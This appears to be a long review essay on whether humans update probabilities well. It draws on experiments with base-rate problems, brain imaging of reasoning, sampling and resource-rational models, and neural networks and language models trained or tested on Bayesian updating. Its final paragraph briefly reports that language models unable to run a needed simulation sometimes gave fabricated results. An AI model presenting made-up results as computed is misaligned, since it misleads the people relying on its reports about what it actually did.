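The students who never saw the numbers could do well just by noticing how often projects that passed turned out to be successes. People learned the typical shift of the cursor in the reaching experiment in a similar way, as did the pigeons that learned to switch keys. None of them had to combine a prior with a likelihood that somebody had told them. People seem to learn probabilities fairly well from cases, but a stated percentage can stop them from doing so.

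Students learn the calculation quickly, especially when they work with counts. Recognising when to use it is much harder, because people can reach the wrong answer without noticing that they have left anything out. There is even less evidence that people learn to do the calculation without effort. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's course improved the share of correct answers, but a student who splits 1,000 imaginary patients into groups is still working through the problem step by step.

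### Reasoning without language

According to the argument for suboptimality, people who do update correctly use slow, deliberate reasoning, which many writers describe as verbal. Brain research provides better evidence that this reasoning is slow and deliberate than that it is verbal.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two kinds of evidence. One comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Researchers find a person's language network, the brain areas that respond to understanding and producing language, by comparing how the brain responds to language and to something similar but meaningless, such as made-up words. They then scan the same areas during other tasks. The language network hardly responds when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or hold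 information in mind. Many of these tasks instead activate the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of effortful problem solving.

Brain damage can show whether an area is necessary for a task, which a scan cannot. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can barely understand or produce sentences but can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and follow a logical argument. Other people speak fluently but have great difficulty reasoning. Deaf children who grow up with little access to any language can still learn mathematics, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language, but they accept that people learn much of what they know through it.

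Even very advanced mathematics seems to make little use of the language network. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of similar standing in the humanities and social sciences. The participants listened to statements about algebra, analysis, topology, geometry and non-mathematical subjects such as history, and judged each true, false or meaningless. Only the mathematicians showed a consistent response to the mathematical statements, in frontal, parietal and lower temporal areas on both sides of the brain. These areas lay largely outside the language network, even though the statements were spoken. In both groups, they overlapped with areas that responded to simple numbers and formulas.

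Studies of logic have found a similar result. Kean and colleagues (2026) scanned healthy adults doing logic tasks and also tested people with severe aphasia. The tasks did not activate the language network, and the patients did as well as healthy people. Working out a general rule from examples activated the multiple-demand network, but drawing conclusions from given premises used areas outside both networks. Monti and colleagues (2009) had also found separate areas for logical inferences and for inferences that depend on language, along with frontal and parietal areas that supported both.

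Some research suggests that reasoning does depend on language. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (2015), patients had to sort cards by a changing rule that they could discover only by trial and error. Most patients completed at least two of the six stages, but none of those with severe language impairment did. Patients who had trouble mainly with grammar often did well, so comprehension may matter more than grammar. These results are hard to interpret because a large brain injury can damage reasoning areas as well as the language areas beside them. A patient who has lost both abilities therefore doesn't settle whether reasoning depends on language, but a patient who reasons well without language shows that language isn't necessary.

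*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025) found activity in language areas while native users of Japanese Sign Language solved picture puzzles. Some of the same areas were active when they watched stories in sign language. This may mean that language and reasoning rely on some of the same brain processes, or that people describe the pictures to themselves while solving the puzzles. The linguist Jeffrey Watumull goes further, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves, but bases this on linguistic theory and aesthetics rather than new experiments.

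### What this implies for probability problems

Updating a probability takes arithmetic and careful reasoning, so the findings on mathematics and logic suggest that it also relies mostly on brain areas outside the language network. This is an inference, because no one in the experiments by Amalric and Dehaene, Kean and colleagues, or Monti and colleagues had to combine a base rate with new evidence.

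The psychologist Wim De Neys and two colleagues came closer in 2008, when they scanned people solving versions of the engineers-and-lawyers problem. When the description and the base rate suggested different professions, a frontal area associated with detecting conflict became more active, even in people who went on to ignore the base rate. Another area, associated with holding back a tempting response, was more active when people followed the base rate. People may therefore sense a conflict without acting on it. But participants only had to choose the likelier profession, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the brain calculates a posterior. It also didn't test whether the language network took part.

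The evidence fits a weaker claim than the one about verbal reasoning: people solve stated probability problems by a slow, general-purpose process that takes one step at a time and has little working memory. In the disease problem, each step is easy, but it is hard to remember the result of one multiplication while doing another without writing the numbers down.

Words may still help with remembering. Many people repeat digits to themselves, using the phonological loop, a short-term store for sounds. *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus* (2024) reviews experiments in which deduction activated a left frontal region that contains language areas, and mentions a heavier load on the phonological loop as one explanation. Inner speech could therefore hold information while the reasoning takes place elsewhere in the brain.

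"General-purpose" is the least certain part of the claim. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025) reports a set of frontal areas for abstract reasoning that is separate from both the language network and the multiple-demand network. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025) links two kinds of reasoning to the right side of the brain, whereas the language network is on the left. If people have areas specialised for formal reasoning, the fourth premise of the argument for suboptimality, that people lack the machinery for updating, needs qualifying. They may have suitable machinery that is slow, or that they rarely use for updating.

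Limited working memory also explains only some of the errors. It can explain why someone who starts the right calculation gets lost halfway through, but not why students in the feedback experiment confidently answered "80%", since they never began that calculation. More memory would not have helped them unless something had first made them doubt their answer.

### Can practice move a skill onto faster machinery?

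People who use a mental abacus show that a slow calculation can become fast. They begin as children, moving beads on a real abacus. On the Japanese type, each column represents one digit and has four beads worth one each and a fifth worth five. With practice, they can move imaginary beads instead, often twitching their fingers as they calculate. The best can add long lists of large numbers faster than most people can read them out.

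In 2012, the psychologists Michael Frank and David Barner reported on children in India who used the method. Listening to and repeating speech disrupted the children's calculations relatively little, as expected if they were using images instead of words. Working memory still limited them. They seemed to store each column as a single visual unit, and they could keep only three or four columns in mind at once. The method helped because each unit held a whole digit, which the children could change with well-practised movements.

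Brain scans fit this explanation. In 2003, the neuroscientist Takashi Hanakawa and colleagues compared six abacus experts with eight other people. During mental arithmetic, the experts made more use of areas that process space and movement, especially at the top of the parietal lobe. The study was small and had no scans from before the experts learned the method, so it could not establish how much of the difference came from practice.

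A trial that Barner and colleagues published in 2016 provides better evidence about learning. They randomly assigned 204 primary-school children in India to extra lessons in either the mental abacus or other mathematics. After three years, the abacus group was better at arithmetic but had not improved in general abilities such as working memory. Children who started with better spatial memory gained more. Practice had given the abacus group a faster way to use the memory they already had, but only for arithmetic.

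Reading and written arithmetic are too recent for people to have evolved brain circuits for them. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks children learn these skills by reusing older brain areas that do a similar job. Reading is the clearest case, since people who learn very different writing systems come to use nearly the same small region of the left visual cortex. In people who can't read, that region responds to things such as faces and objects.

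Dehaene (2017) applies the theory to advanced mathematics, arguing that it reuses brain areas that deal with time, number and space. In an experiment published in 2009, Dehaene and colleagues trained a computer program to tell from parietal lobe activity whether people were moving their eyes left or right. The program could then tell, better than chance, whether people were subtracting or adding, as if they were moving along a number line. Reuse doesn't depend on vision, though. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, found that blind mathematicians used much the same network as sighted ones. The blind mathematicians also had activity in the part of the brain that normally handles vision, which may have taken on a new function.

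It is less clear that expertise causes these differences. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari said that nobody yet knew whether becoming a mathematician changes how a person does arithmetic, and suggested scanning people as they learn advanced mathematics. Reuse may also weaken a brain area's original function. The mathematicians in Amalric and Dehaene's experiment responded less strongly to faces in an area next to one that responded to numbers. If mathematics had taken over some of that tissue, the missing machinery for updating might also have to displace something useful, which matters for the argument's final premise. But the mathematicians' brains may have been different before they learned any mathematics.

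If Dehaene is right, updating would be easiest to speed up in a form that suits older circuits, such as movement along a line. The odds version of Bayes's theorem can be put in this form by taking logarithms, so that each piece of evidence moves the log odds by a fixed distance. Alan Turing and other codebreakers used such a scale during the Second World War. They measured in decibans, and odds are converted to decibans by multiplying their base-10 logarithm by ten. In the disease problem, the prior odds of 1 to 99 are about −20 decibans and a positive test adds about 9. The total is −11, which gives odds of about 1 to 12.6 and a probability of about 7%, close to the exact answer of 7.8%.

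The codebreakers' clerks could look up the scores for each clue and add them up without knowing any probability theory. Someone who practised with such a scale for years might learn to update as quickly as an abacus expert adds. But practice at adding scores would not have taught the clerks to choose the hypotheses or work out what each kind of clue was worth, which the codebreakers had already done for them.

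## Whether the errors are the best use of limited resources

The codebreakers' tables of scores saved the clerks from thinking through each clue, and the mind may save effort with shortcuts of its own. The main defence of human thinking is that its errors are a side effect of good shortcuts. On this view, an engineer who had to build a mind with only a human brain's time, memory and computing power would produce one that made similar mistakes.

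### Counting the cost of thinking

In the classic theory of rationality, people choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory takes no account of the effort of working this out. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose judging people by a standard that does. A resource-rational person thinks in whatever way maximises

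expected value of the resulting decision − cost of the thinking

Thinking about a problem takes time and effort that could have gone into something else. Griffiths uses this idea to explain why psychologists see people as error-prone while computer scientists admire how many kinds of problem people can solve. Limited computing power forces people to use shortcuts, which cause errors, but it also forces them to be good at choosing shortcuts.

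The Monty Hall game shows how the rule works. Switching wins two-thirds of the time, but suppose a player has kept no tally of past results and can only recall individual games. A player who recalls one game at random and makes the choice that would have won it switches two-thirds of the time and wins 56% of games. A player who recalls three games and goes with the majority wins 58%. A player who could recall an unlimited number would always switch and win 67%.

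If a win is worth $1 and recalling each game takes 2 cents' worth of effort, recalling only one is best. Recalling two more would add about 2.5 cents to the expected winnings but take 4 cents' worth of effort. If a win is worth $10, the best number is 17.

The students who switched about as often as switching won may therefore have been saving effort in a game played for points. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, cite experiments in which people chose the likelier option more often when the rewards were larger, as this explanation predicts.

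### Judging from a few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, who are psychologists, developed the idea into a model of how people estimate probabilities. Their example is a fairground stall where people throw balls at coconuts. To judge the chance of hitting one, a person remembers or imagines a few throws and counts the hits. If the only throw that comes to mind was a hit, the simplest estimate is 100%, which is clearly too confident. The Bayesian sampler corrects for this with a prior about how likely things are in general:

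estimate = (hits + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of samples, and β sets the strength of the prior. With β = 1, every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible under the prior, and the formula adds one hit and one miss to what the person saw. One hit in one throw then gives an estimate of about 67% instead of 100%.

This correction pulls estimates towards one half. Suppose someone's experience implies that an event is 90% likely, and they draw eight samples. On average 7.2 of them are hits, so the average estimate is

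(7.2 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.82

With the correction, an event with a 10% chance gets an average estimate of 18%, and one with a 50% chance stays at 50%. These estimates are more accurate than uncorrected ones, although they look conservative because they avoid the extremes. If all probabilities are equally common, using the plain proportion in one sample as the estimate gives an average squared error of 1/6, and the correction reduces it to 1/18.

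The drawback is that the formula's estimates can be inconsistent. If the one remembered throw hit the coconut and knocked it off, the formula gives a probability of 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut off and 1/3 for a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to 2/3, the probability of a hit, but they add up to 1.

The model can also explain why people sometimes rate two things together as more likely than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Suppose someone's experience implies a 10% chance of frost on a random day and an 8% chance of both frost and ice. Checking for two things takes longer, so they might draw eight samples for frost but only four for the pair. The prior has more influence when the sample is smaller, and the average estimates are 18% for frost and 22% for both.

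A rival model produces the same averages without any clever correction. *Surprisingly Rational*, a 2012 paper, set out Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise" account, in which people count the cases they remember but sometimes misremember whether the event happened. If this happens to one memory in ten, an event with a 90% chance again gets an average estimate of 82%. The pull towards one half could therefore be a sensible precaution or the result of faulty memory, so it is not evidence of good design by itself.

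The models do disagree about conditional questions, such as how likely frost is on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about pairs of weather conditions like these. The sampler best fit the average answers of 40 people, and the noise model best fit those of 18. In a second experiment with 84 people, the sampler fit best for 52 and the noise model for 32. The results were less clear when the researchers compared the models with individual answers. The sampler did better if people drew few samples, but in the second experiment the noise model did better once the researchers allowed for more samples.

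Zhu and colleagues also warn against concluding that people's estimates are as rational as possible, because a different prior would have kept the estimates consistent on average and been no harder to calculate with. They suggest that people may apply the same correction to all events because real events aren't labelled as simple or combined.

The correction also can't explain the typical answer to the disease problem, which is 80%. The average estimate always lies between 50% and the probability that the samples reflect. Someone whose samples reflected the correct 7.8% would answer 16% on average with eight samples and 36% with one. To answer 80% on average, people would have to be drawing samples of the wrong thing.

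### Reusing old answers

In *A Theory of Learning to Infer* (2020), the cognitive scientist Ishita Dasgupta and three colleagues offered an explanation for such answers. They proposed that the brain learns to go straight from the features of a problem to an answer, rather than working out every problem from scratch. It adjusts its answers to be as accurate as possible on average over the problems it meets. Because its capacity is limited, it becomes accurate on common problems at the expense of rare ones.

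Suppose the two possibilities were about equally common in most of the problems someone has seen. If a test is right 80% of the time for both, a positive result is then 80% likely to be correct. Giving the test's accuracy as the answer works very well for such problems and requires no arithmetic, but it fails badly in the taxi problem, where blue taxis are rare. Someone who had mostly seen problems with informative base rates and weak evidence would learn to rely too much on the base rate instead, and would look conservative. Dasgupta and colleagues found in an experiment that changing the mix of problems could make people underuse either the prior or the evidence.

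*A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions* describes a related system, in which the brain starts from a belief it reached earlier under similar conditions and then refines it. Such a system would make its worst errors when an unusual problem looked familiar and the person saw no reason to refine the first answer. The students in the feedback experiment who confidently answered "80%" fit this description.

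Their later behaviour is harder to defend. Those who knew the base rate and the accuracy of the test ended up further from the truth than those who knew neither, so they could have improved their answers with no extra effort by ignoring both numbers. They could not have known this at the start, but a system that reuses answers to save effort also needs to detect when an answer keeps failing.

### Predictions about everyday life

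People should do well on ordinary questions if their shortcuts suit the problems they usually meet. Griffiths and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked students questions such as how long a man of a given age would live, or how much a film would earn in total if it had earned a given amount so far. The students had to rely on what they already knew, and none of the questions included a probability.

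The prior in each case is how common different totals are in the real world, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took from records. The likelihood assumes that someone is equally likely to come across a film at any point in its earnings, so the chance of coming across it at $10 million is proportional to 1 divided by its final total. The ideal prediction is the total that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

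The best way to predict depends on the shape of the prior. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the best guess for an 18-year-old's lifespan is close to that average, and for a 96-year-old's it is only a few years more than 96. Film takings have no typical size, since most films earn little and a few earn a great deal. If the number of films with a total of T is proportional to 1/T^1.5, the best prediction is always 1.59 times the takings so far, or about $16 million for a film that has taken $10 million.

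The students' median predictions were close to the ideal ones for most topics, and followed a different pattern for lifespans than for films. Their predictions for the reigns of Egyptian pharaohs were too long, probably because they overestimated how long pharaohs usually ruled. Lieder and Griffiths cite the study as evidence that people reason almost optimally in natural conditions.

But a group's median prediction can be better than its members' individual predictions. The psychologist Michael Mozer and two colleagues showed in 2008 that a group would produce similar medians even if each member knew only a few examples and chose the smallest one above the figure in the question. Griffiths and two others later questioned the same people repeatedly, and their results suggested that individuals know more than this. Even if each person did know only a few examples, people would be making useful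 predictions from very little information, as the sampling models assume.

### Ten bits per second

This defence of human errors requires some resource to be scarce, and the estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second suggests that processing capacity is. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* derives the figure from tasks such as typing. An expert types about 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. Slow fingers don't seem to be the reason for the low rate, because the rate is similar when people memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube to solve it blindfolded. One record-holder memorised the cube in 5.5 seconds. It has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he or she took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Other estimates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and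 50 for recognising objects.

The comparison with the senses is less secure. The gigabit-per-second figure comes from multiplying the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye by the 270 bits per second that each can transmit. Much of that information is repeated, because neighbouring cells usually receive similar light. The typing estimate leaves out predictable information, so a fair comparison would leave it out of the visual signal too.

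The ratio also depends on where researchers measure the input. According to *The restless brain*, about 10 billion bits per second reach the retina, but only a million leave it and 10,000 arrive at the relevant layer of the visual cortex. Comparing 10 bits per second with the 10,000 that reach the cortex gives a ratio of 1,000 instead of 100 million.

Other objections concern the output. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher, but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the figure counts high-level choices, such as which face of a Rubik's cube to turn, but not the work of carrying them out, such as controlling the grip and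 the finger muscles. Jiang adds that people might have a faster internal stream of plans that never shows in their behaviour, and that nobody has measured one.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show which resource is scarce. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* calculates that a single nerve cell in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. Storage looks plentiful too. The brain's synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, but someone who learned at a memory champion's pace day and night for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes. Markus Meister, who co-wrote the paper, told The Transmitter in *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that psychologists' talk of limited neural resources is "almost comically unspecific" about what the resource is.

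The clearest limit is that people can follow only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one by one, though considering several at once would be a great advantage. The paper suggests that people may have inherited this limit from early sea animals, whose brains had to steer one body towards one source of food. If so, people could be thinking as well as the limit allows, even though the limit makes poor use of their billions of nerve cells.

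The speed limit also explains little about the disease problem, because three whole-number percentages carry about 20 bits in total, which a person could take in within a few seconds at this rate.

### Can the defence be refuted?

Bowers and Davis's complaint about adjustable priors applies to this defence too. Two models can both follow Bayes's theorem perfectly and still give very different answers because their priors differ. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013) describes someone who sees photographs of priests, all of them men, and judges whether all 400,000 priests are men. One model starts with a reasonable chance that they are, and each photograph raises it. Another assumes that each priest is equally likely to be a man or a woman, whatever the others are. Under that assumption, the chance after ten photographs is still only 1 in 2 to the power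 of 399,990.

Resource-rational analysis also accounts for the effort of thinking, which is another thing researchers can adjust. If someone answers "80%", the right calculation must have taken more effort than it was worth, and if they answer "7.8%", it must have taken less. A defender of the theory who decides how much effort the calculation took after seeing the answer can explain either one. Researchers can also choose which method they assume people use. *The samplr package* describes software with several sampling algorithms that reproduce patterns in people's probability judgments, choices, response times and confidence, but a researcher who can choose among several algorithms is more likely to find one that fits.

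Researchers can test the defence by separately measuring the resources that thinking uses, or by changing what is at stake. In the memory experiments by Lee and colleagues, people remembered more colours when the questions required it, as the defence predicts. In a more demanding test, the economist Benjamin Enke and colleagues gave more than 1,000 students in Nairobi reasoning problems, including ones about base rates. Some students could earn more than a month's income. These students spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

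If the students had been neglecting base rates to save effort, such a large reward should have been enough to make them try harder. A defender of this explanation can reply that they didn't know a better method and couldn't have found one by trying harder. That is plausible, since people do much better after a short course. But it means that most of the effort lies in learning the method, not using it, and a defender who accepts this comes close to conceding that people lack the machinery for updating.

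In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, the philosopher Levy (2023) objects to the defence even where its models fit. Levy discusses a model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall, in which they run a rough physical simulation in their heads a few times and see how often the tower collapses. Engineers use the same method, but they run the simulation so many times that the result is bound to be nearly right. The model's creators estimated that people run it between three and seven times.

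An estimate from so few runs can be far off. Zhu and colleagues mention that the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli wanted more than 25,000 samples before being practically certain that an estimate was within two percentage points of the true value. Levy therefore doesn't accept that people are approximately Bayesian just because a model that approximates Bayes's theorem describes them well. Some people even judge a tower more likely to fall in a particular way than to fall at all, which no Bayesian reasoner would do.

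Levy accepts that resource-rational models may describe people accurately. But these models concern the best way to achieve goals with limited means, whereas Bayesian rationality concerns what to believe given the evidence. In Levy's view, defenders who move from one to the other have changed the question. This objection matters less if the question is only whether the brain is well designed for its limits.

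### What changes with a larger budget

When Lieder and Griffiths work out the best way to think, they treat people's resources as fixed, and they note that a large enough change in those resources may require a new analysis. In the Monty Hall example, a player who got $1 for a win and paid 2 cents for each game recalled did best by recalling one game, and won 56% of the time. If recalling a game cost a fifth of a cent, the player would do best by recalling 17 games, and would win 64% of the time. Both players are resource-rational, so we can't work out how well the second will do from knowing that the first can't do better at 2 cents a game.

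Machines can have much greater resources than people. Griffiths gives the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly what a person would produce by talking nonstop for more than 5,000 years. Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most when they face the same limits, as a space probe might with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

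If people make errors because their resources are limited, a mind with more resources should make fewer. This explanation is therefore a reason to expect that human performance can be exceeded, although many people use it to argue that human thinking is already close to the best possible. The room for improvement depends on the task. In the Monty Hall game, no number of samples can raise the winning rate above 67%, and 17 samples are enough to get most of the possible gain.

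More computation also can't correct every kind of error. People draw mental samples from their own picture of the world, so taking more samples brings an estimate closer to what that picture implies, even if the picture is wrong. Someone who thinks pharaohs usually ruled for 40 years will overestimate their reigns however long they think about it. A system with plenty of computation may also use it badly. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, gave inconsistent probability estimates much as people do, although the arithmetic would have taken a negligible fraction of the computation either model used to write a sentence.

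## Neural networks trained to update on evidence

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had ample computing power for consistent probability judgments, but they were trained mainly to predict text. Researchers have trained other neural networks specifically to update on evidence, and can measure how large such a network has to be, how close it comes to the exact answer and how much training it needs. These measurements are relevant to the argument that human thinking is suboptimal, which assumes that updating is not too hard for a brain and that the machinery the brain lacks for it would not crowd out something more useful.

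### Training on made-up datasets

When there are too many hypotheses to weigh one at a time, statisticians usually approximate the posterior with a long calculation that they have to repeat for each new set of data. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proposed doing most of the work in advance. Training their system, a prior-data fitted network, takes four steps:

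1. Write a program that generates artificial datasets, each following a rule that the program picks at random. The program serves as the prior, because it determines which rules are common and which are rare.
2. Generate a dataset and hide the answer for one of its data points.
3. Give the network the rest of the dataset and have it assign a probability to each possible value of the hidden answer. The less probability it gives to the true value, the larger the penalty.
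4. Adjust the network's connections slightly to reduce the penalty, then start again with a new dataset.

After enough repetitions, the network can make a prediction from a real dataset it wasn't trained on. The signals travel through the network once, with no further learning.

Nobody programs Bayes's theorem into the network. It approaches the Bayesian answer because of the penalty, which is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the true value. Suppose the program generates women with the disease and test results from the earlier example, and the network has to give the chance that a woman with a positive result is ill. If it always answers 80%, its average penalty is

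0.078 × (−ln 0.80) + 0.922 × (−ln 0.20) = about 1.50

If it answers 7.8%, the average penalty is

0.078 × (−ln 0.078) + 0.922 × (−ln 0.922) = about 0.27

No other answer has a lower average penalty. Müller and colleagues proved more generally that a network flexible enough to represent the Bayesian predictions gets the lowest possible average penalty by making exactly those predictions.

Real networks only approximate exact Bayesian predictions. Müller and colleagues tested how closely they do so using Gaussian processes, a way of fitting smooth curves for which statisticians can calculate the exact Bayesian prediction. The network's predictions and margins of error were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness of the curves was also unknown, no exact formula existed, but the network predicted the hidden points better than two standard methods did. It was more than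 200 times faster than one of them and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, not counting training, which is needed only once for each prior.

Later networks can predict new data points and also estimate the whole posterior for the unknown quantities behind the data. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* that these estimates were about as good as those from the usual slow methods. But the approximation gets harder as problems grow. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), networks' predictions were further from the Bayesian one when the data had more dimensions or the prior mixed more kinds of task.

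### Predictions from real tables

The best-known prior-data fitted network is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. For instance, it can use the records of past borrowers to estimate whether a new borrower will repay a loan. It learned from millions of artificial tables, many of them generated from random cause-and-effect relationships.

The first version could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). The second, published in Nature in 2025, could handle 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, describes the second as the first system of its kind to beat carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees, which had been the default method for such data for decades. The next version, described in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), did better than XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosted tree program,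 on every classification dataset in a benchmark of small and medium-sized tables. However, XGBoost ran on its default settings, so this was a weaker test than a comparison with a tuned version.

Dataset size is still a limitation. *Tydra* (2026) explains that the computation TabPFN needs rises with the square of the number of rows, because the network compares every row with every other. Ten times as many rows therefore need about 100 times as many comparisons. TabPFN-3 compresses the rows before comparing them and can take a million rows, but only 200 columns.

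TabPFN's success depends on its prior as well as its updating. Its designers' program generates training tables from random chains of cause and effect, so the network can do well on real tables only if those chains resemble the processes behind real data. The resemblance is good but not perfect, since extra training on real tables made TabPFN-2.5 more accurate.

### Small networks and exact answers

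Nobody knows the exact posterior for a table of borrowers, so *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tested small networks, mainly transformers, on artificial tasks with known answers. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.

In one task, a secret code matches each of 20 symbols with a different partner, and a transformer with 2.7 million parameters receives the pairs one at a time. After 12 pairs, eight possible partners remain for the next symbol, all equally likely, so the correct amount of uncertainty is 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, too many to memorise. The transformer's estimates of the uncertainty were off by only 0.003 bits on average.

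Another task involves a process that jumps at random between five hidden states. Each state produces certain visible symbols more often than others, and the network has to track the probability of each state as symbols arrive. At every step it must do a full Bayesian update and allow for the chance that the process has moved since the last symbol. The transformer's average error was less than 0.0001 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, the length used in training, and about 0.03 bits on sequences of 50. A simpler network of the same size, with no built-in way of relating one part of the sequence to another, was off by about 0.4 bits at both lengths.

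The hidden process had different probabilities in every sequence, and the network received them at the start, much as people receive the percentages in the disease problem. So a system can learn to use stated probabilities quickly and almost perfectly. The network's 2.7 million connections would be a negligible share of the synapses in a human brain, which number on the order of 100 trillion. This comparison is rough, because an artificial connection is more precise than a synapse and the network could do nothing else, such as read a problem in words. But the network's small size makes a shortage of brain tissue a less likely explanation for why people lack such a circuit.

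The transformer, however, was trained on 6.4 million sequences. A person working through one every ten seconds, without a break, would need two years to get through that many. People get that much practice at seeing, but not at solving probability problems.

The design of the network also matters. An older type, which compresses all its input into a summary of fixed size, solved the secret codes almost as well as the transformer but could not track the hidden process. Agarwal and colleagues claim exact updating only for tasks like these two, in which the network rules out possibilities or follows a changing state, and not for the general problem of choosing between statistical models.

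### Teaching language models to update

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models update well without special training. The models acted as booking assistants for 624 simulated travellers. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveller preferred. The model had to work out from these choices how much the traveller cared about price, departure time, duration and number of stops.

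A program that applied Bayes's theorem exactly picked the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Human volunteers improved from 39% to 47%. The language models, now several generations old, ended between 37% and 58%. Guessing would score 33%. Most of the models improved little after the first round, and telling them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then gave three of the smaller models extra training. One version of each model learned from examples in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. Another learned from the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its mistakes. They also tested the trained models on two tasks that had not been part of the training: recommending hotels and choosing products in an online shop. Google's Gemma 2 gave these final accuracies:

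| Training | Flights | Hotels | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Bayesian program's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The other two models showed the same order on all three tasks. The skill therefore carried over, even to shopping, where the preferences were too varied for the researchers to build a Bayesian program. Models trained directly on shopping still did better there.

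The models learned more from the Bayesian program's mistaken guesses than from correct answers, probably because in the early rounds nobody could work out the correct answer from the evidence, so it was partly noise to a learner. The program's guess always followed from the evidence, so each example showed how to use that evidence.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked for signs of updating inside Gemma 2, since the models could have learned only to copy the program's style of recommendation. In the version that had learned from the Bayesian program, activity in the middle layers matched the program's estimates of the traveller's preferences fairly well. The match was weaker in the version that had learned from correct answers. Copying the first version's internal estimates into the second improved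 the second's recommendations, but not to the first version's level. The Bayesian training had apparently produced both better estimates and a better way of turning them into choices.

### Do language models share human errors?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up people's mistakes. Early models made similar mistakes. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do.

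*Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) gave several OpenAI models a version of Edwards's poker-chip task, with balls drawn from one of two bingo cages. Each participant's score was their chance of choosing the right cage divided by the best possible chance. People scored over 96%, partly because even a poor estimate can favour the right cage. GPT-3.5 often ignored the prior and scored 12% to 22% less than people. GPT-4 usually tried to apply Bayes's theorem but made mistakes in the algebra. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than people, and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored close to 100%.

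More recent models sometimes make the opposite of the human error. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could stand in for human participants, using tasks that included the engineers-and-lawyers problem. All the models gave lower answers when there were 30 engineers than when there were 70. Three of them often repeated the base rate, as if the description contained no information.

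Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 to judge the chances of various results in the 2020 US election, using the profiles of 553 people who had answered the same questions. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added to 100%, while people's often did not. It sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy, rating two results together as more likely than one of them, but unlike some people, it never rated them together as more likely than each of them separately.

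*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about recent models. It tested them on invented families of proteins with made-up names, so that they could not rely on anything they had read. A model had to identify a protein from eight possibilities by choosing experiments and updating on the results, and it was given the prior and all the other probabilities it needed. When the models had to answer immediately, they updated so badly that by the end every one of them gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did.

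Newer models came close to the exact posterior when they could reason before answering, and the best of them matched the Bayesian program. Most of their remaining errors were in arithmetic. In a harder version with no exact formula, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified that it needed a simulation but could not run one, and models in this position sometimes gave fabricated results. Once Gemini could write and run code, it did as well as the Bayesian program.

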